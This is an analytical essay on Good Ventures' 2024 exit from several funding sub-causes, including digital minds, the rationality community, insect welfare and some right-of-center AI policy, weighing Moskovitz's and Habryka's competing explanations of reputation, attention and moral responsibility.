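The founders were closely involved in Open Philanthropy's earliest days, when staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna. Later they left more to the staff, and their involvement rose and fell. Berger wrote in his March 2024 letter that Tuna in particular had recently wanted to engage more, and that he worked more closely with both founders than he had before becoming sole chief executive in July 2023.

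Some staff decisions would therefore "reflect input from Cari and Dustin", though he said the couple's deference to staff was appropriate and he expected it to continue.

Berger gave no examples of decisions that had changed. A reader asked for some on the EA Forum and reported three months later that Berger hadn't answered. By then Moskovitz had given a less reassuring account in the comments on the Good Ventures announcement. He wrote that he had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust by default, and that he didn't "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgment either. This is hard to reconcile with the level of deference Berger had expected in March, unless relations changed a great deal during the spring.

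Berger also wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's programs had little or no connection to EA, and that he hoped to tie the organization less closely to a movement whose conduct and image it could not control. He planned to hire a new head of communications and revise how Open Philanthropy presented itself to the public. Concern about reputation was thus part of the organization's plans before Good Ventures announced any withdrawal.

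In his February 2024 essay *Works in Progress*, Moskovitz discussed Bankman-Fried in a section about overconfident effective altruists. He wrote that he obeyed the law as a rule rather than deciding case by case whether breaking it would do more good. This was an ethical objection to reckless altruism, and he might have held it even if no newspaper had written about FTX.

### When the caution began

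In Aceso Under Glass' podcast interview *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. In Habryka's account, a good project's reputational risk from then on had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

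Habryka has a stake in the matter, since Lightcone lost funding, but other people's accounts partly support him. Berger's letter dates from the end of the period Habryka names. Daniel's evaluation of Wytham Abbey, from about the same time, shows an employee adjusting his work to the founders' likely reaction, which fits Habryka's description of staff who avoided doubtful cases. Listeners who discussed the interview on LessWrong were more divided about the motive. One objected that saying Moskovitz had become "more concerned about his reputation" left out too much of what Moskovitz himself had said. Habryka replied, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings while confirming "the broad strokes".

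The reasons for funding changes early in the period are less certain. Berger took over from Karnofsky in July 2023, so a change in what Open Philanthropy would fund around then could reflect new management as well as a more cautious donor. The refusal to fund most of Lightcone's work also dates from 2023, and Habryka at first attributed it to a low opinion of the projects.

The press stories don't provide a clear starting point either. A commenter on the Good Ventures announcement observed that most of the past year's bad press had concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, with Wytham Abbey a possible exception. AI policy had drawn some of the harshest coverage and stayed in the portfolio. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue, and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. On this view, a donor who supports fewer things has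 fewer to defend, whether or not reporters have noticed them yet.

His account suggests that the change was gradual. He wrote that he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much". He and his colleagues first tried to deal with troublesome grants one at a time, but he found that he could not judge well enough, when a grant was made, how it would turn out. By June 2024 he had decided to give up whole areas of work.

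## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas but would leave "a handful of sub-causes", narrower lines of work within those areas. It said these sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, and that no whole program would close. By default, it also no longer planned to expand into new causes in the near term.

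Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It had already told the grantees who would be immediately affected. It wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, some of which it hoped other donors would take. It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, an explanation some readers took for a euphemism.

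When Berger shared the news on the EA Forum, he said his staff would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up the founders' attention. He apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. He gave one example of a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund: digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

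### Reconstructing the list

Neither organization published a list of the exits. Commenters asked for one so that other donors and prospective founders would know where money might run short. When a reader asked for more detail about particular decisions, Moskovitz replied that any information he shared gave people something else to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead".

The list below therefore comes from scattered remarks, mostly in the comments on the announcement. Moskovitz later deleted his account, and the forum now shows his comments and some other people's as anonymous, so the list includes only remarks whose content makes clear that he wrote them.

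| Area | Best evidence | How well attested | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it in June 2024 | Confirmed, as an area Good Ventures would not enter | Disputed |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Muehlhauser acknowledged it in November 2024 | Confirmed, but the limits are unknown | Yes |
| Parts of the rationality community | Moskovitz's comments, and an email Habryka received | Strong, but the limits are unknown | Largely |
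| Macrostrategy and futurism | Berger's later remark that Good Ventures would consider more of it | Implied | Partly |
| Insects, shrimp and other invertebrates | Moskovitz's comments and an account of one grantee's losses | Strong | No |
| Wild animals | The same account, and other commenters | Fairly strong, but no donor confirmed it | No |
| Gene editing | One commenter | Weak | No |

Digital minds is the best documented of these areas, but it may not count as an exit, since Berger described it as a potential new area. A commenter familiar with Rethink Priorities' finances thought the organization had also lost significant funding for work on AI sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

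People in the field disagree about whether such work counts as AI safety. Habryka said the researchers he knew had chosen it because of their views on how AI would develop. Another commenter suggested that developers might one day pay AI systems to reveal that their goals differ from the intended ones, which would require knowing whether the systems want anything. Someone else replied that an AI would suspect a trick, because its developers could more easily manipulate its beliefs than prove their good faith. Another reader thought most of these questions could wait until more capable AI could help answer them.

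The entry for the rationality community, the network around LessWrong, is based on an explicit statement by the donor, Moskovitz, who wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance. Which organizations this covered is much less clear. Habryka concluded from the email that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone. In the same discussion he mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and several other projects as examples of past grants that he believed had drawn other wealthy donors to the field, not as a list of cuts.

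Macrostrategy, the study of very large questions about humanity's future, is on the list because of a statement Berger made in October 2025. When Good Ventures partly reversed course that month, he wrote that it was now open to a wider range of proposals in macrostrategy and right-of-center AI policy. This implies that it was less open before, but we can't tell from his remark when the restriction began or how much money it affected.

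Manifold, its charitable offshoot Manifund and the Manifest festival came up in discussions of the cuts, but someone involved with them said they had never received money through Open Philanthropy and so had no funding to lose. That person speculated that Manifest's choice of speakers had made them look like a reputational risk.

One commenter said that the farm animal welfare budget wasn't changing, and that money from the abandoned lines of work would go to others in the same area. The commenter was replying to a reader who thought Good Ventures was taking money from animals to spend on AI. AI safety as a whole probably didn't lose money either. Good Ventures meant to keep increasing its grants in existing areas, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* puts commitments to technical AI safety research in 2024 at roughly $50 million. Berger thought in retrospect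 that this rate of spending had been too slow.

### How much money was involved

Good Ventures didn't say which year's giving it used to calculate its percentages. Based on Habryka's figure of roughly $600 million a year, the exits were worth at most $30 million. Good Ventures reports giving about $579 million in 2023, including $155 million for GiveWell's recommended charities and related grants. Based on that total, the maximum is $29 million.

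Open Philanthropy's own totals are higher than Good Ventures' figure. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported more than $650 million in recommended grants for 2022, and Berger's letter the next year put annual giving above $750 million. The difference may come from grants recommended in one year and paid in another, or from other donors' money. At $750 million, the most that Good Ventures could have withdrawn rises to about $38 million. Habryka's $30 million is therefore a reasonable round number for that maximum, and the actual sum may have been a good deal smaller.

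Applying the 10 percent limit to the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 gives a rough ceiling of $17 million a year for exits in those areas. Any exits in AI policy would be additional.

These are small shares of a very large budget, but a cut can be a large share of a grantee's budget. Suppose a focus area spends $150 million a year, including $4.5 million (3 percent) on one sub-cause, and a nonprofit in that sub-cause gets $1.5 million of its $2 million budget from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures leaves the sub-cause, the focus area loses 3 percent of its spending and the nonprofit loses three-quarters of its income. Other nonprofits in the sub-cause will probably be seeking replacement money from the same few donors at the same time. One commenter compared this to a mass layoff, after which everyone in town applies for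 the same jobs, and argued that a donor in this position should leave slowly.

The animal grants vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy lists a 2024 grant of $200,000 to New York University's wild animal welfare program and another of $12.38 million to the charity Mercy for Animals for corporate campaigns. The second is about 60 times as large as the first, so a donor could stop funding several programs the size of the university's without much change in the total for farm animals. Meanwhile, Good Ventures' grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months.

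The percentages also leave out some of the decision's effects. Refusing to fund an area Good Ventures had never entered, such as digital minds, would add nothing to the 5 percent, however much good the work might have done. Dollars are also a poor measure of what the field lost if some grants do far more good than others, and Berger's 2024 letter described some opportunities in the catastrophic-risk portfolio as very far above the funding bar. If the abandoned work included several of these, it could have accounted for much more than 5 percent of the benefit. Nobody has published estimates that would show whether it did.

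### How the new rule worked

Habryka thought Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the same aims, rather than simply concentrating on fewer priorities. AI safety remained one of its priorities, but a group could work on it full time and still be ineligible because of how it worked or whom it worked with. He gave Lightcone as an example.

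Moskovitz at first took this as an accusation of lying. He then accepted much of it, writing that he had needed "broad strokes" to cut back the areas that were causing trouble, because he couldn't know all the grantees himself. He had looked for areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential". Habryka answered that he wouldn't call the announcement a lie, but it should have made the nature of the policy clearer. Since the donor and his critic agreed on this much, the policy probably excluded whole categories of work without judging each grant on its merits.

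In the interview with Aceso Under Glass, Habryka also claimed that even grants outside the excluded categories now had to be obviously low-risk.

Suppose a hypothetical retreat for AI researchers has 40 guests, one of whom once wrote something offensive. An employee who has spent two months investigating the grant thinks the chance of an embarrassing news story is 1 percent. A donor who sees only the guest's name and a one-page summary might guess 10 percent. They could reconcile their estimates in a short phone call. Without one, the employee has to guess how a donor she rarely speaks to will react to the summary, and it is easiest to drop the retreat. A good grant outside the excluded areas can fail this way just because it takes a while to explain.

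The evidence for this claim is weaker because Habryka was describing conversations inside another organization. At the end of the episode, the hosts read Open Philanthropy's written reply aloud and invited anyone who disagreed with Habryka to record a separate episode.

Comments on the announcement by Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, partly support Habryka. A reader asked whether the organization could still do what it thought most effective. Berger replied that staff had never had complete freedom, since every grant went through review, but that they and he would now face somewhat more constraints. Habryka predicted that staff, if surveyed, would describe a huge shift and say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a matter of judgment.

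Based on Habryka's impression of the staff, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, with people avoiding things nobody had forbidden because they expected him to dislike them. He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

It was also unclear whether Open Philanthropy staff could still look for other donors to fund work that Good Ventures had ruled out. An anonymous commenter, citing sources they wouldn't name, was fairly confident that employees had been told to stop working on the excluded areas, and suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders wanted to drop those areas too. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to this work if a new donor wanted to pay for it, and noted that his post had twice invited such donors to get in touch. Muehlhauser later wrote that Open Philanthropy had helped direct other donors' money to some of the organizations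 Good Ventures had stopped funding, which supports Berger's account, at least for those organizations.

Good Ventures can't be blamed for every refusal, however. When a listener summarized the interview as saying that Open Philanthropy would make good grants if Good Ventures let it, Habryka replied in the LessWrong comments on the Aceso Under Glass episode that he didn't believe this and thought Open Philanthropy had made serious mistakes of its own. Another commenter, who had read through about four years of its grants, judged that nearly all those that might plausibly help with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) dated from before Karnofsky left. If this one reader is right, the staff's own choices had changed the portfolio before June 2024.

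### Right-of-center AI policy

The longest argument was about whether Good Ventures would pay for AI policy work on the political right. Habryka had written that Open Philanthropy was averse to funding policy work that was "even slightly right of center". The leader of an EA organization replied only, "This is false," and Habryka complained that such a denial from someone so senior gave readers nothing to assess.

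In his November 2024 lukeprog post, Muehlhauser wrote that AI policy work aimed at conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected". He said that most people in the field leaned left, as did their contacts, so his team regularly recommended right-of-center proposals to "several funders". A reader noted that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of them. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it wasn't the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as fuzzy, liable to change, and very different from what Habryka had claimed. Another reader asked which kinds he meant but got no answer in the discussion.

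"Some time ago" could mean before or after June 2024, so this restriction may have been separate from the announced exits. Good Ventures still funded people who work with Republicans, and Muehlhauser gave the Horizon fellows as an example. It presumably wanted to avoid grants closer to funding a conservative group that lobbies for AI rules on conservative grounds, which is different from funding a fellow who advises a Republican senator.

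Muehlhauser didn't think the restriction should change anyone's plans, because he thought good proposals were scarcer than money. Other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found only a few good proposals in years of looking. He urged anyone who wanted to start or expand such a group to apply.

Habryka doubted this. He thought Muehlhauser's team didn't meet most of the people who could do the work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He also thought founders had a strong reason to avoid the right if the largest donor wouldn't support them there. He said one or two projects he knew of had eventually found funding, but that Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful on the whole. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had judged those projects weak, and thought the team should get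 credit for not backing proposals just because they were right of center.

To check the public record, Habryka also gave the AI model o1-preview a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked about politically right-leaning ones. He concluded that his claim had no public counterexamples in the United States, though he acknowledged that less than a year of grants under the new policy couldn't prove much. Other commenters pointed to grants that didn't concern AI. Three went to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration, and one from 2021 funded criminal justice reform at the American Conservative Union. Another supported a center-right think tank in Norway, which Habryka dismissed as irrelevant to American politics.

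The spreadsheet couldn't have settled the matter anyway, because Open Philanthropy's database was almost identical to Good Ventures' own. A search would have found nothing even if Muehlhauser was right that other donors were paying for right-of-center work.

Muehlhauser and Habryka could both be partly right. Good proposals may have been scarce in 2024, but the number of proposals depends on what people expect to get funded. Someone deciding whether to leave a job and start a conservative AI policy group will look first at the largest donor. The reader who had noticed the omission didn't criticize Good Ventures for declining work that conflicted with its values, but he thought a donor of its size should say openly which areas it would not fund, so that people could plan around it. Someone who wanted to start a conservative AI policy group that summer would have found no mention of the restriction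 in the June statement, and Muehlhauser acknowledged it in November only because a reader had asked.

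## Competing explanations of why Good Ventures withdrew

Good Ventures explained its withdrawal in a single paragraph, citing limited attention, and EA Forum readers argued at length about what it meant. Habryka thought the donors feared for their reputation. Some readers thought Moskovitz felt morally responsible for whatever his money paid for, and Moskovitz himself objected to people the rationality community was willing to give a platform. These explanations overlap, but each implies a different way for grantees to regain the funding. For example, discretion might satisfy a donor who fears bad publicity, but it would not satisfy one who feels responsible for the work itself.

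Moskovitz took part in the argument, so the evidence about his motives is unusually direct. His profile page still shows several of the now anonymous comments under his name, including those on political retribution, insect welfare, the rationality community and paying for a platform. The content of the others makes clear that he wrote them too.

### Limited attention

In its statement, Good Ventures described having expanded too fast. It had added many focus areas and strategies in a couple of years to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving, one high enough to use up the fortune instead of preserving it. This had "stretched us too thin". It now wanted fewer strategies, ones on which its leaders felt "more bought in".

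Moskovitz gave much the same account in the comments. He wrote that money had once felt almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had assumed everything else they needed was infinite too.

Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example. He had spent a long time thinking about whether to fund it instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and still wasn't convinced. It didn't cost much, but the number of small areas like it kept growing, and he preferred to see someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel". Decisions like this can tire a donor even when there is no hostile press coverage.

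FTX's collapse added to Moskovitz's burden in a way that had little to do with the scandal. While FTX was giving money away, he felt that the field was starting to have several large donors who could share the work of choosing and defending grants. After FTX failed, he became "quite fixated" on finding other donors. He wrote that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

Some readers found the official explanation hard to believe. One asked why research on digital minds should take up more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, a much larger field. Another pointed out that Good Ventures already relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its thinking about grants, and wondered why it couldn't hand over these burdens too. This commenter suggested that critics blame the donor no matter who chose the grant. They also suggested that Open Philanthropy's staff might look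 for the best individual grants without taking enough responsibility for how their money changes a field, which would leave that worry to Tuna and Moskovitz.

The commenter called this speculative, but it fits Moskovitz's admission that he didn't fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. Delegating saves a donor little time if he feels he has to check the results.

### Fear for reputation

Habryka offered two guesses about what "limited capacity" really meant. One was that Tuna and Moskovitz didn't think the abandoned areas were valuable, and Open Philanthropy didn't have time to change their minds. The other was that the couple had strong opinions about work that might hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might burden them further.

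Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. He called the second "basically right", but added that the harm fell on the EA movement and its brand as well as on him and Tuna. He gave the example of research on digital minds, which he thought encourages people to believe that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

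Many readers concluded that he had admitted the cuts were about public relations. He then added a note to his comment saying he was "taking it back" because what he had meant to affirm seemed to be "universally misunderstood by readers".

One reader told Moskovitz that he seemed to have backtracked from reputation to a different explanation, limited energy. Moskovitz replied that he had liked the part of Habryka's sentence after the "or", which he took to cover more than reputation. Habryka's later comments made Moskovitz think that Habryka had meant only public relations, and that he himself had been wrong to agree. Habryka answered that he had never meant only that.

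Moskovitz called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as other constraints, tighter than money. His retraction doesn't cancel his first answer, though, because he withdrew his agreement with a sentence he thought people were misreading and never said that reputation was irrelevant. Elsewhere in the discussion he wrote that he couldn't separate himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise".

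Moskovitz also said that his digital minds example wasn't about reputation. But it is still a reputational reason, because the field's reputation would suffer if the public came to regard AI safety as science fiction, even though that association wouldn't harm his own.

Moskovitz's remarks about politics count against the simplest version of Habryka's theory. In 2024 he was anxious about "potential retribution from our national political work", which he called a stressful side hustle, but he continued because he believed in it. A donor who only wanted to avoid trouble would have given up national politics long before shrimp welfare. The political attacks on AI safety donors in 2026 make his anxiety look reasonable.

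In the other remark, Moskovitz said that explaining his decisions would give people more to attack. He later explained that he meant effective altruists, who were disputing the boundaries of the new policy on the forum and in his private messages. What looked like fear of the press was therefore partly a wish for fewer arguments with his own side.

### Responsibility for what he paid for

One commenter thought Moskovitz was closer to a virtue ethicist, and that everyone was misreading him as a utilitarian worried about publicity. On this reading, he cares about acting well and answering for what he does, not only about the consequences. He had found too many grants he didn't endorse, so he wanted to do fewer things and do them properly.

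Habryka replied that this didn't fit how often Moskovitz mentioned concrete costs. He thought Moskovitz believed that every grant he didn't endorse used up social and political capital and meant he had to defend it. Moskovitz answered that endorsement explained some but not all of his thinking.

Moskovitz was more emphatic in another comment. He wrote that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, but he cared about where his responsibility lay. He said he was tired of waking up to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discovering that he had paid for the platform.

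Secrecy apparently wouldn't have solved this problem, because what upset him was where the money came from.

### Objection to the rationality community's norms

Moskovitz thought the people he loathed had found an audience through what rationalists call decoupling, the habit of judging what someone says about one subject separately from their opinions on others. He thought this habit had become "a kind of purity test", which let in people with the most fringe opinions so long as they held one contrarian view that was true. He wrote that rationalists actively made room for such people, even in other groups' spaces. He added that he couldn't choose EA's norms for it, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

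Habryka thought this confused tolerance with approval. He wrote that rationalists don't dismiss someone's work on one topic because of their shunned opinions on another, but are very selective about whom they come to respect. He also argued that any platform that works properly will host people its creators can't stand. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but saw it as his job to let readers form their own opinions. Another reader thought LessWrong was about as edgy as the EA Forum, and that blaming rationalists for Manifest was unfair because it was just as much an EA event.

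Habryka is probably right that a discussion site would be much less useful for working out what is true if it removed everybody its largest donor disliked. But Moskovitz was declining to fund Lightcone, not asking it to remove anyone, and the value of open discussion doesn't oblige any particular person to pay for it.

A commenter on Habryka's podcast interview argued that people may cite reputation when their objection is moral. For example, people who object to racist views at a conference may say that the speakers will put others off, because this is quicker than arguing at length about what counts as racism. The commenter guessed that Moskovitz had cut ties mainly because he thought some of the rationality community's views and actions were racist, but admitted to knowing little of the background. Moskovitz called a recent forum post a "stark example" of what he disliked, but did not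 specify which opinions he meant.

The guess about Moskovitz may be wrong, but donors and employees who say that a grant would look bad may also think it is bad.

### Why an independent endowment would not shield him

A reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large one-time sum to a legally independent organization, which would then choose its own grants. This would let Good Ventures keep supporting unusual work without having to answer for it, because it could tell critics that it didn't control the grants.

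Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept such an answer. He had concluded that people hold donors responsible for every grant that results from their decisions, even when others make the decisions in between.

Moskovitz cited his experience with Chesa Boudin, a reformist district attorney in San Francisco whom voters recalled in 2022. He wrote that he and Tuna were "largely reviled" in the city for supporting Boudin, although he hadn't voted for Boudin or in the recall. According to Moskovitz, their only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. They had issued a statement explaining this, but it helped only a little.

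The grant records suggest a closer connection. Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 for San Francisco Rising, a coalition that organizes marginalized communities, to work on "prosecutor accountability". Open Philanthropy's staff thought the project could help the city's "recently elected prosecutor" carry out reforms. Boudin had won his election in November 2019. Longterm Wiki's *San Francisco Rising* dates support for the coalition to February 2020 and lists another $50,000 in February 2021 for criminal justice reform in the city.

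Moskovitz may have had a different group in mind. But if these grants came from his money, his critics in San Francisco had somewhat more reason to link him to Boudin than he realized. The grants were tiny compared with what Good Ventures gives in a year, so he may never have heard of them. That would support his larger complaint, since he couldn't defend grants he didn't know about.

Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program became a separate organization called Just Impact, but Fox News later criticized Coefficient Giving over donations to groups that Fox associated with defunding the police, and named Moskovitz and Tuna as its main funders. The criticism seems to concern grants made before the split, so it shows that a donor can still be criticized for a program's past grants after spinning it off. It is weaker evidence about an endowment, which would make grants that the donor had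 no part in choosing.

Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect Moskovitz, and thought putting extra layers between a donor and a grant to avoid the association damages trust. He still wanted an endowment because it would add a funder with its own judgment. He had argued for one for years but now thought it was too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea if the field still couldn't attract several large donors.

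An endowment would have saved Tuna and Moskovitz a great deal of attention, because they could have made one large decision and left the rest to others. But in this exchange, Moskovitz objected that people would still blame him. Limited attention therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless we count the time he would spend answering the blame.

### Matching the explanations to the exits

| Explanation | Would a secret grant solve the problem? | Would an endowment solve it? | What it explains poorly |
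|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for reputation | Yes | No, critics would still blame him | Why he continued his political work |
| Limited attention | Only partly, since he would still have to consider the grant | Mostly | Why he didn't want an endowment |
| Moral responsibility | No | Probably not | Why he left areas he considered valuable and harmless |
| Objection to platforms | No | Probably not | Why he left insect welfare |

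No single explanation covers everything Good Ventures gave up. Limited attention and Moskovitz's weak conviction about the cause best explain the withdrawal from insect welfare, while the withdrawal from digital minds fits a mixture of limited attention and concern for the field's reputation. Moskovitz said that digital minds deserved moral concern and that he hoped another donor would fund the research, but he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

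The rationality community is the most important case for AI safety, and his moral objection alone would probably have been enough for Good Ventures to withdraw from it. Nobody in the June debate explained the restriction on right-of-center AI policy, so we can't assign it to a row of the table.

Reputation probably contributed to several of these decisions, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was sufficient for any of them. Habryka's theory is therefore too simple, though he was right that the official statement left out a lot.

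### Why small, unusual areas go first

Moskovitz's comments imply a simple model, although he never wrote one down. In it, each area requires a fixed amount of the donor's attention and carries a fixed reputational risk, whatever its budget. He has to learn about insect welfare before he can defend it, and this takes as long for a $1 million program as for a $50 million one. A mocking headline would also be about as unpleasant for either program.

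Let *b* be the area's annual budget in millions of dollars. Let *r* be how much good a dollar does there compared with a dollar in the donor's next-best use, so that *r* = 2 means twice as much. Let *c* be the fixed cost. We can measure it in the same units, so *c* = 3 means the donor would give up as much good as $3 million normally does to be rid of the burden. The area is worth keeping if

(*r* − 1) × *b* > *c*

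The numbers below are made up.

| Area | Budget (*b*) | Good per dollar (*r*) | Extra good | Fixed cost (*c*) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and conventional | 60 | 1.2 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Small and unusual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The donor closes the small area and keeps the large one, even though a dollar does much more good in the small one. Spending has positive expected value in both, but the small area's budget is too low to justify the fixed cost of keeping it open. Its budget would have to exceed $3 million, or $6 million if the area's strangeness doubled that cost.

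This also suggests why a donor might close several small areas at once. Ten of them would cost $20 million a year, about 3 percent of a $600 million budget. Closing them all would lose 20 units of extra good but remove a burden of 30. Good Ventures' exits could therefore have greatly reduced stress, even though the financial change was modest.

Another donor who already knows and cares about the small area might have a fixed cost of only 0.5, and would then gain 1.5 by taking over. Moskovitz could therefore stop funding insect welfare and sincerely hope that someone else would continue. But if nobody does, the world loses the extra good, offset only by whatever he does with his freed attention.

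Critics could dispute either *r* or *c*. Habryka thought the unusual work was far more valuable than the donors realized, and called it the heart of a community responsible for most of the movement's impact. If *r* were 5 instead of 2, the small area would produce 8 units of extra good and easily keep its funding. He also thought Moskovitz overestimated *c*, because a donor doesn't have to defend everything he funds.

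It is also unclear what *c* should include. Everyone loses the hours that Moskovitz would otherwise spend on AI safety, but his stress mainly affects him. Someone who cares only about doing the most good might ask a billionaire to put up with a lot of stress. Moskovitz didn't accept that standard, and wrote that he would rather leave potential value on the table than continue as he was.

The model can't show whether attention or reputation mattered more, since *c* includes both. It also fits the rationality community badly, because if Moskovitz objected to paying for a platform, a larger budget would only have strengthened his objection.

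### Whether the cuts followed the bad press

Most of the recent bad press concerned work that Good Ventures would continue to fund. The reputational explanation predicts something like this, although it seemed a serious problem for that explanation when a reader pointed it out. AI policy was a large area in which the donors had confidence, so they could justify the bad press. Moskovitz said that Good Ventures would still fund "a lot of weird things".

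Good Ventures may instead have made the cuts to prevent future embarrassment. A commenter familiar with animal welfare said the abandoned animal work hadn't caused public relations problems, but that people saw it as a risk.

Readers disagreed about whether funding work on digital minds was a reputational risk. One said that even his highly educated friends thought it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems. He could imagine a damaging article about rich people in Silicon Valley putting imaginary robot minds ahead of millions of real, suffering ones. Habryka replied that a hostile writer can distort anything, and that intelligent people would understand why someone might study the question. He thought a movement that tried to control AI minds without asking whether they had moral value had "pretty seriously lost its path".

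Neither man had much evidence about how the public would react. A donor who is unsure about this and doesn't plan to make the area a priority has little reason to take the risk of finding out.

### Whether giving way invites more pressure

Habryka also thought that Moskovitz's caution could backfire by showing that threats to his reputation worked, which might make his life more unpleasant overall. Habryka was less sure of this than of his other views. He pointed out that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without losing much influence, and suggested that Moskovitz could fund what he thought was good without explaining or defending it.

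The comparison with yachts isn't very convincing. Donors to AI policy work want politicians to listen to their grantees, whereas a yacht owner doesn't usually need legislators to take his views on yachts seriously. Moskovitz's experience in San Francisco also suggests that people will come up with their own explanation for a grant if the donor doesn't give one.

The broader worry is harder to dismiss. The withdrawal didn't stop the donors from being attacked in 2026, though the attacks aren't evidence that it provoked anyone. Moskovitz had already complained in 2024 that people blamed him even for things Good Ventures didn't do. A donor as large as Good Ventures can't escape criticism by cutting a few percent of its grants, because the cuts also draw criticism.

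### Whether unusual work attracts or repels other donors

Habryka's main practical objection was that strange ideas had brought money into the field. He believed that a large share of the funding that didn't come through Open Philanthropy existed because unusual research had attracted Jaan Tallinn and two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Jed McCaleb and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. That research included work on decision theory, on uploading human minds to computers and on how far a civilization could spread through space. He argued that if Good Ventures stopped supporting such work, the field would become less attractive to future donors like Tallinn.

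Moskovitz found it hard to believe that the three donors were involved because of anything Open Philanthropy had funded. He thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He wrote that as more areas came to trouble him, the movement had also become "less and less appealing to other funders", and he believed the two trends were related. He told Habryka to treat his own departure as evidence of how the community looked to people it might want to attract. Habryka conceded that he should change his mind somewhat.

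Both could be right about different people. The donors who had already joined mostly liked strange ideas, so we can't learn from them how many others those ideas had put off. Moskovitz did not name any donor who had stayed away because of them.

Wealthy people may be hard to persuade. Someone who had spent years pitching effective giving to them wrote, in a post praising Good Ventures, that almost none of these conversations had led anywhere, even when the person seemed very excited. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, staff spent an entire day hosting an extremely rich visitor, who eventually gave £5,000. If this is typical, the movement might not attract many new donors whether it becomes more respectable or stays strange.

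Stronger evidence shows that unusual work can become ordinary. The commenter familiar with animal welfare pointed to research on wild animals, which had looked risky when it began in EA, and said outsiders now saw the leading organization as a normal scientific group. The commenter also noted that corporate campaigns for chickens existed before EA money arrived, whereas projects such as stunning shrimp before slaughter could find funding only because EA was willing to consider odd ideas. A donor who waits until an idea is respectable avoids most of the embarrassment but relies on others to fund the early work.

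### The chilling effect

Habryka warned that AI risk was too complicated for a funder "to enshrine what conclusions people are allowed to reach". Researchers who follow an argument honestly will sometimes reach unpopular conclusions. If they expect to lose their funding for doing so, they may avoid the subject, and the donor won't learn what they would have found. Moskovitz replied that he agreed with this in spirit but not with how rationalists practiced it. He suggested they find funders who sincerely shared their approach.

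Moskovitz acknowledged an unintended chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff. He emphasized that the employees didn't all think alike, and said that many surely still agreed with Habryka rather than him and that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost their job over the change. But he didn't work in their office, and he trusted Habryka's sense of their feelings more than his own. Habryka said he might send him examples over the following months.

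The exchange was generous, though the two had disagreed for much of the discussion. But Moskovitz's promise to reduce the effect was hard to reconcile with his decision to say less about his reasons, because saying less left employees guessing what he would dislike. A commenter who broadly supported the withdrawal still wished that Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy had described the risks they saw in each area, so that other donors could decide whether to accept them.

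### Sharing the costs among more donors

Nearly everyone in the debate wanted more large donors. Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a "structural risk" and thought other donors would also reduce the demands on Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz hoped those donors would share the work of making decisions, persuading people and defending grants. The commenter who supported the withdrawal thought it was healthy for projects to be funded by people who wholeheartedly believed in them.

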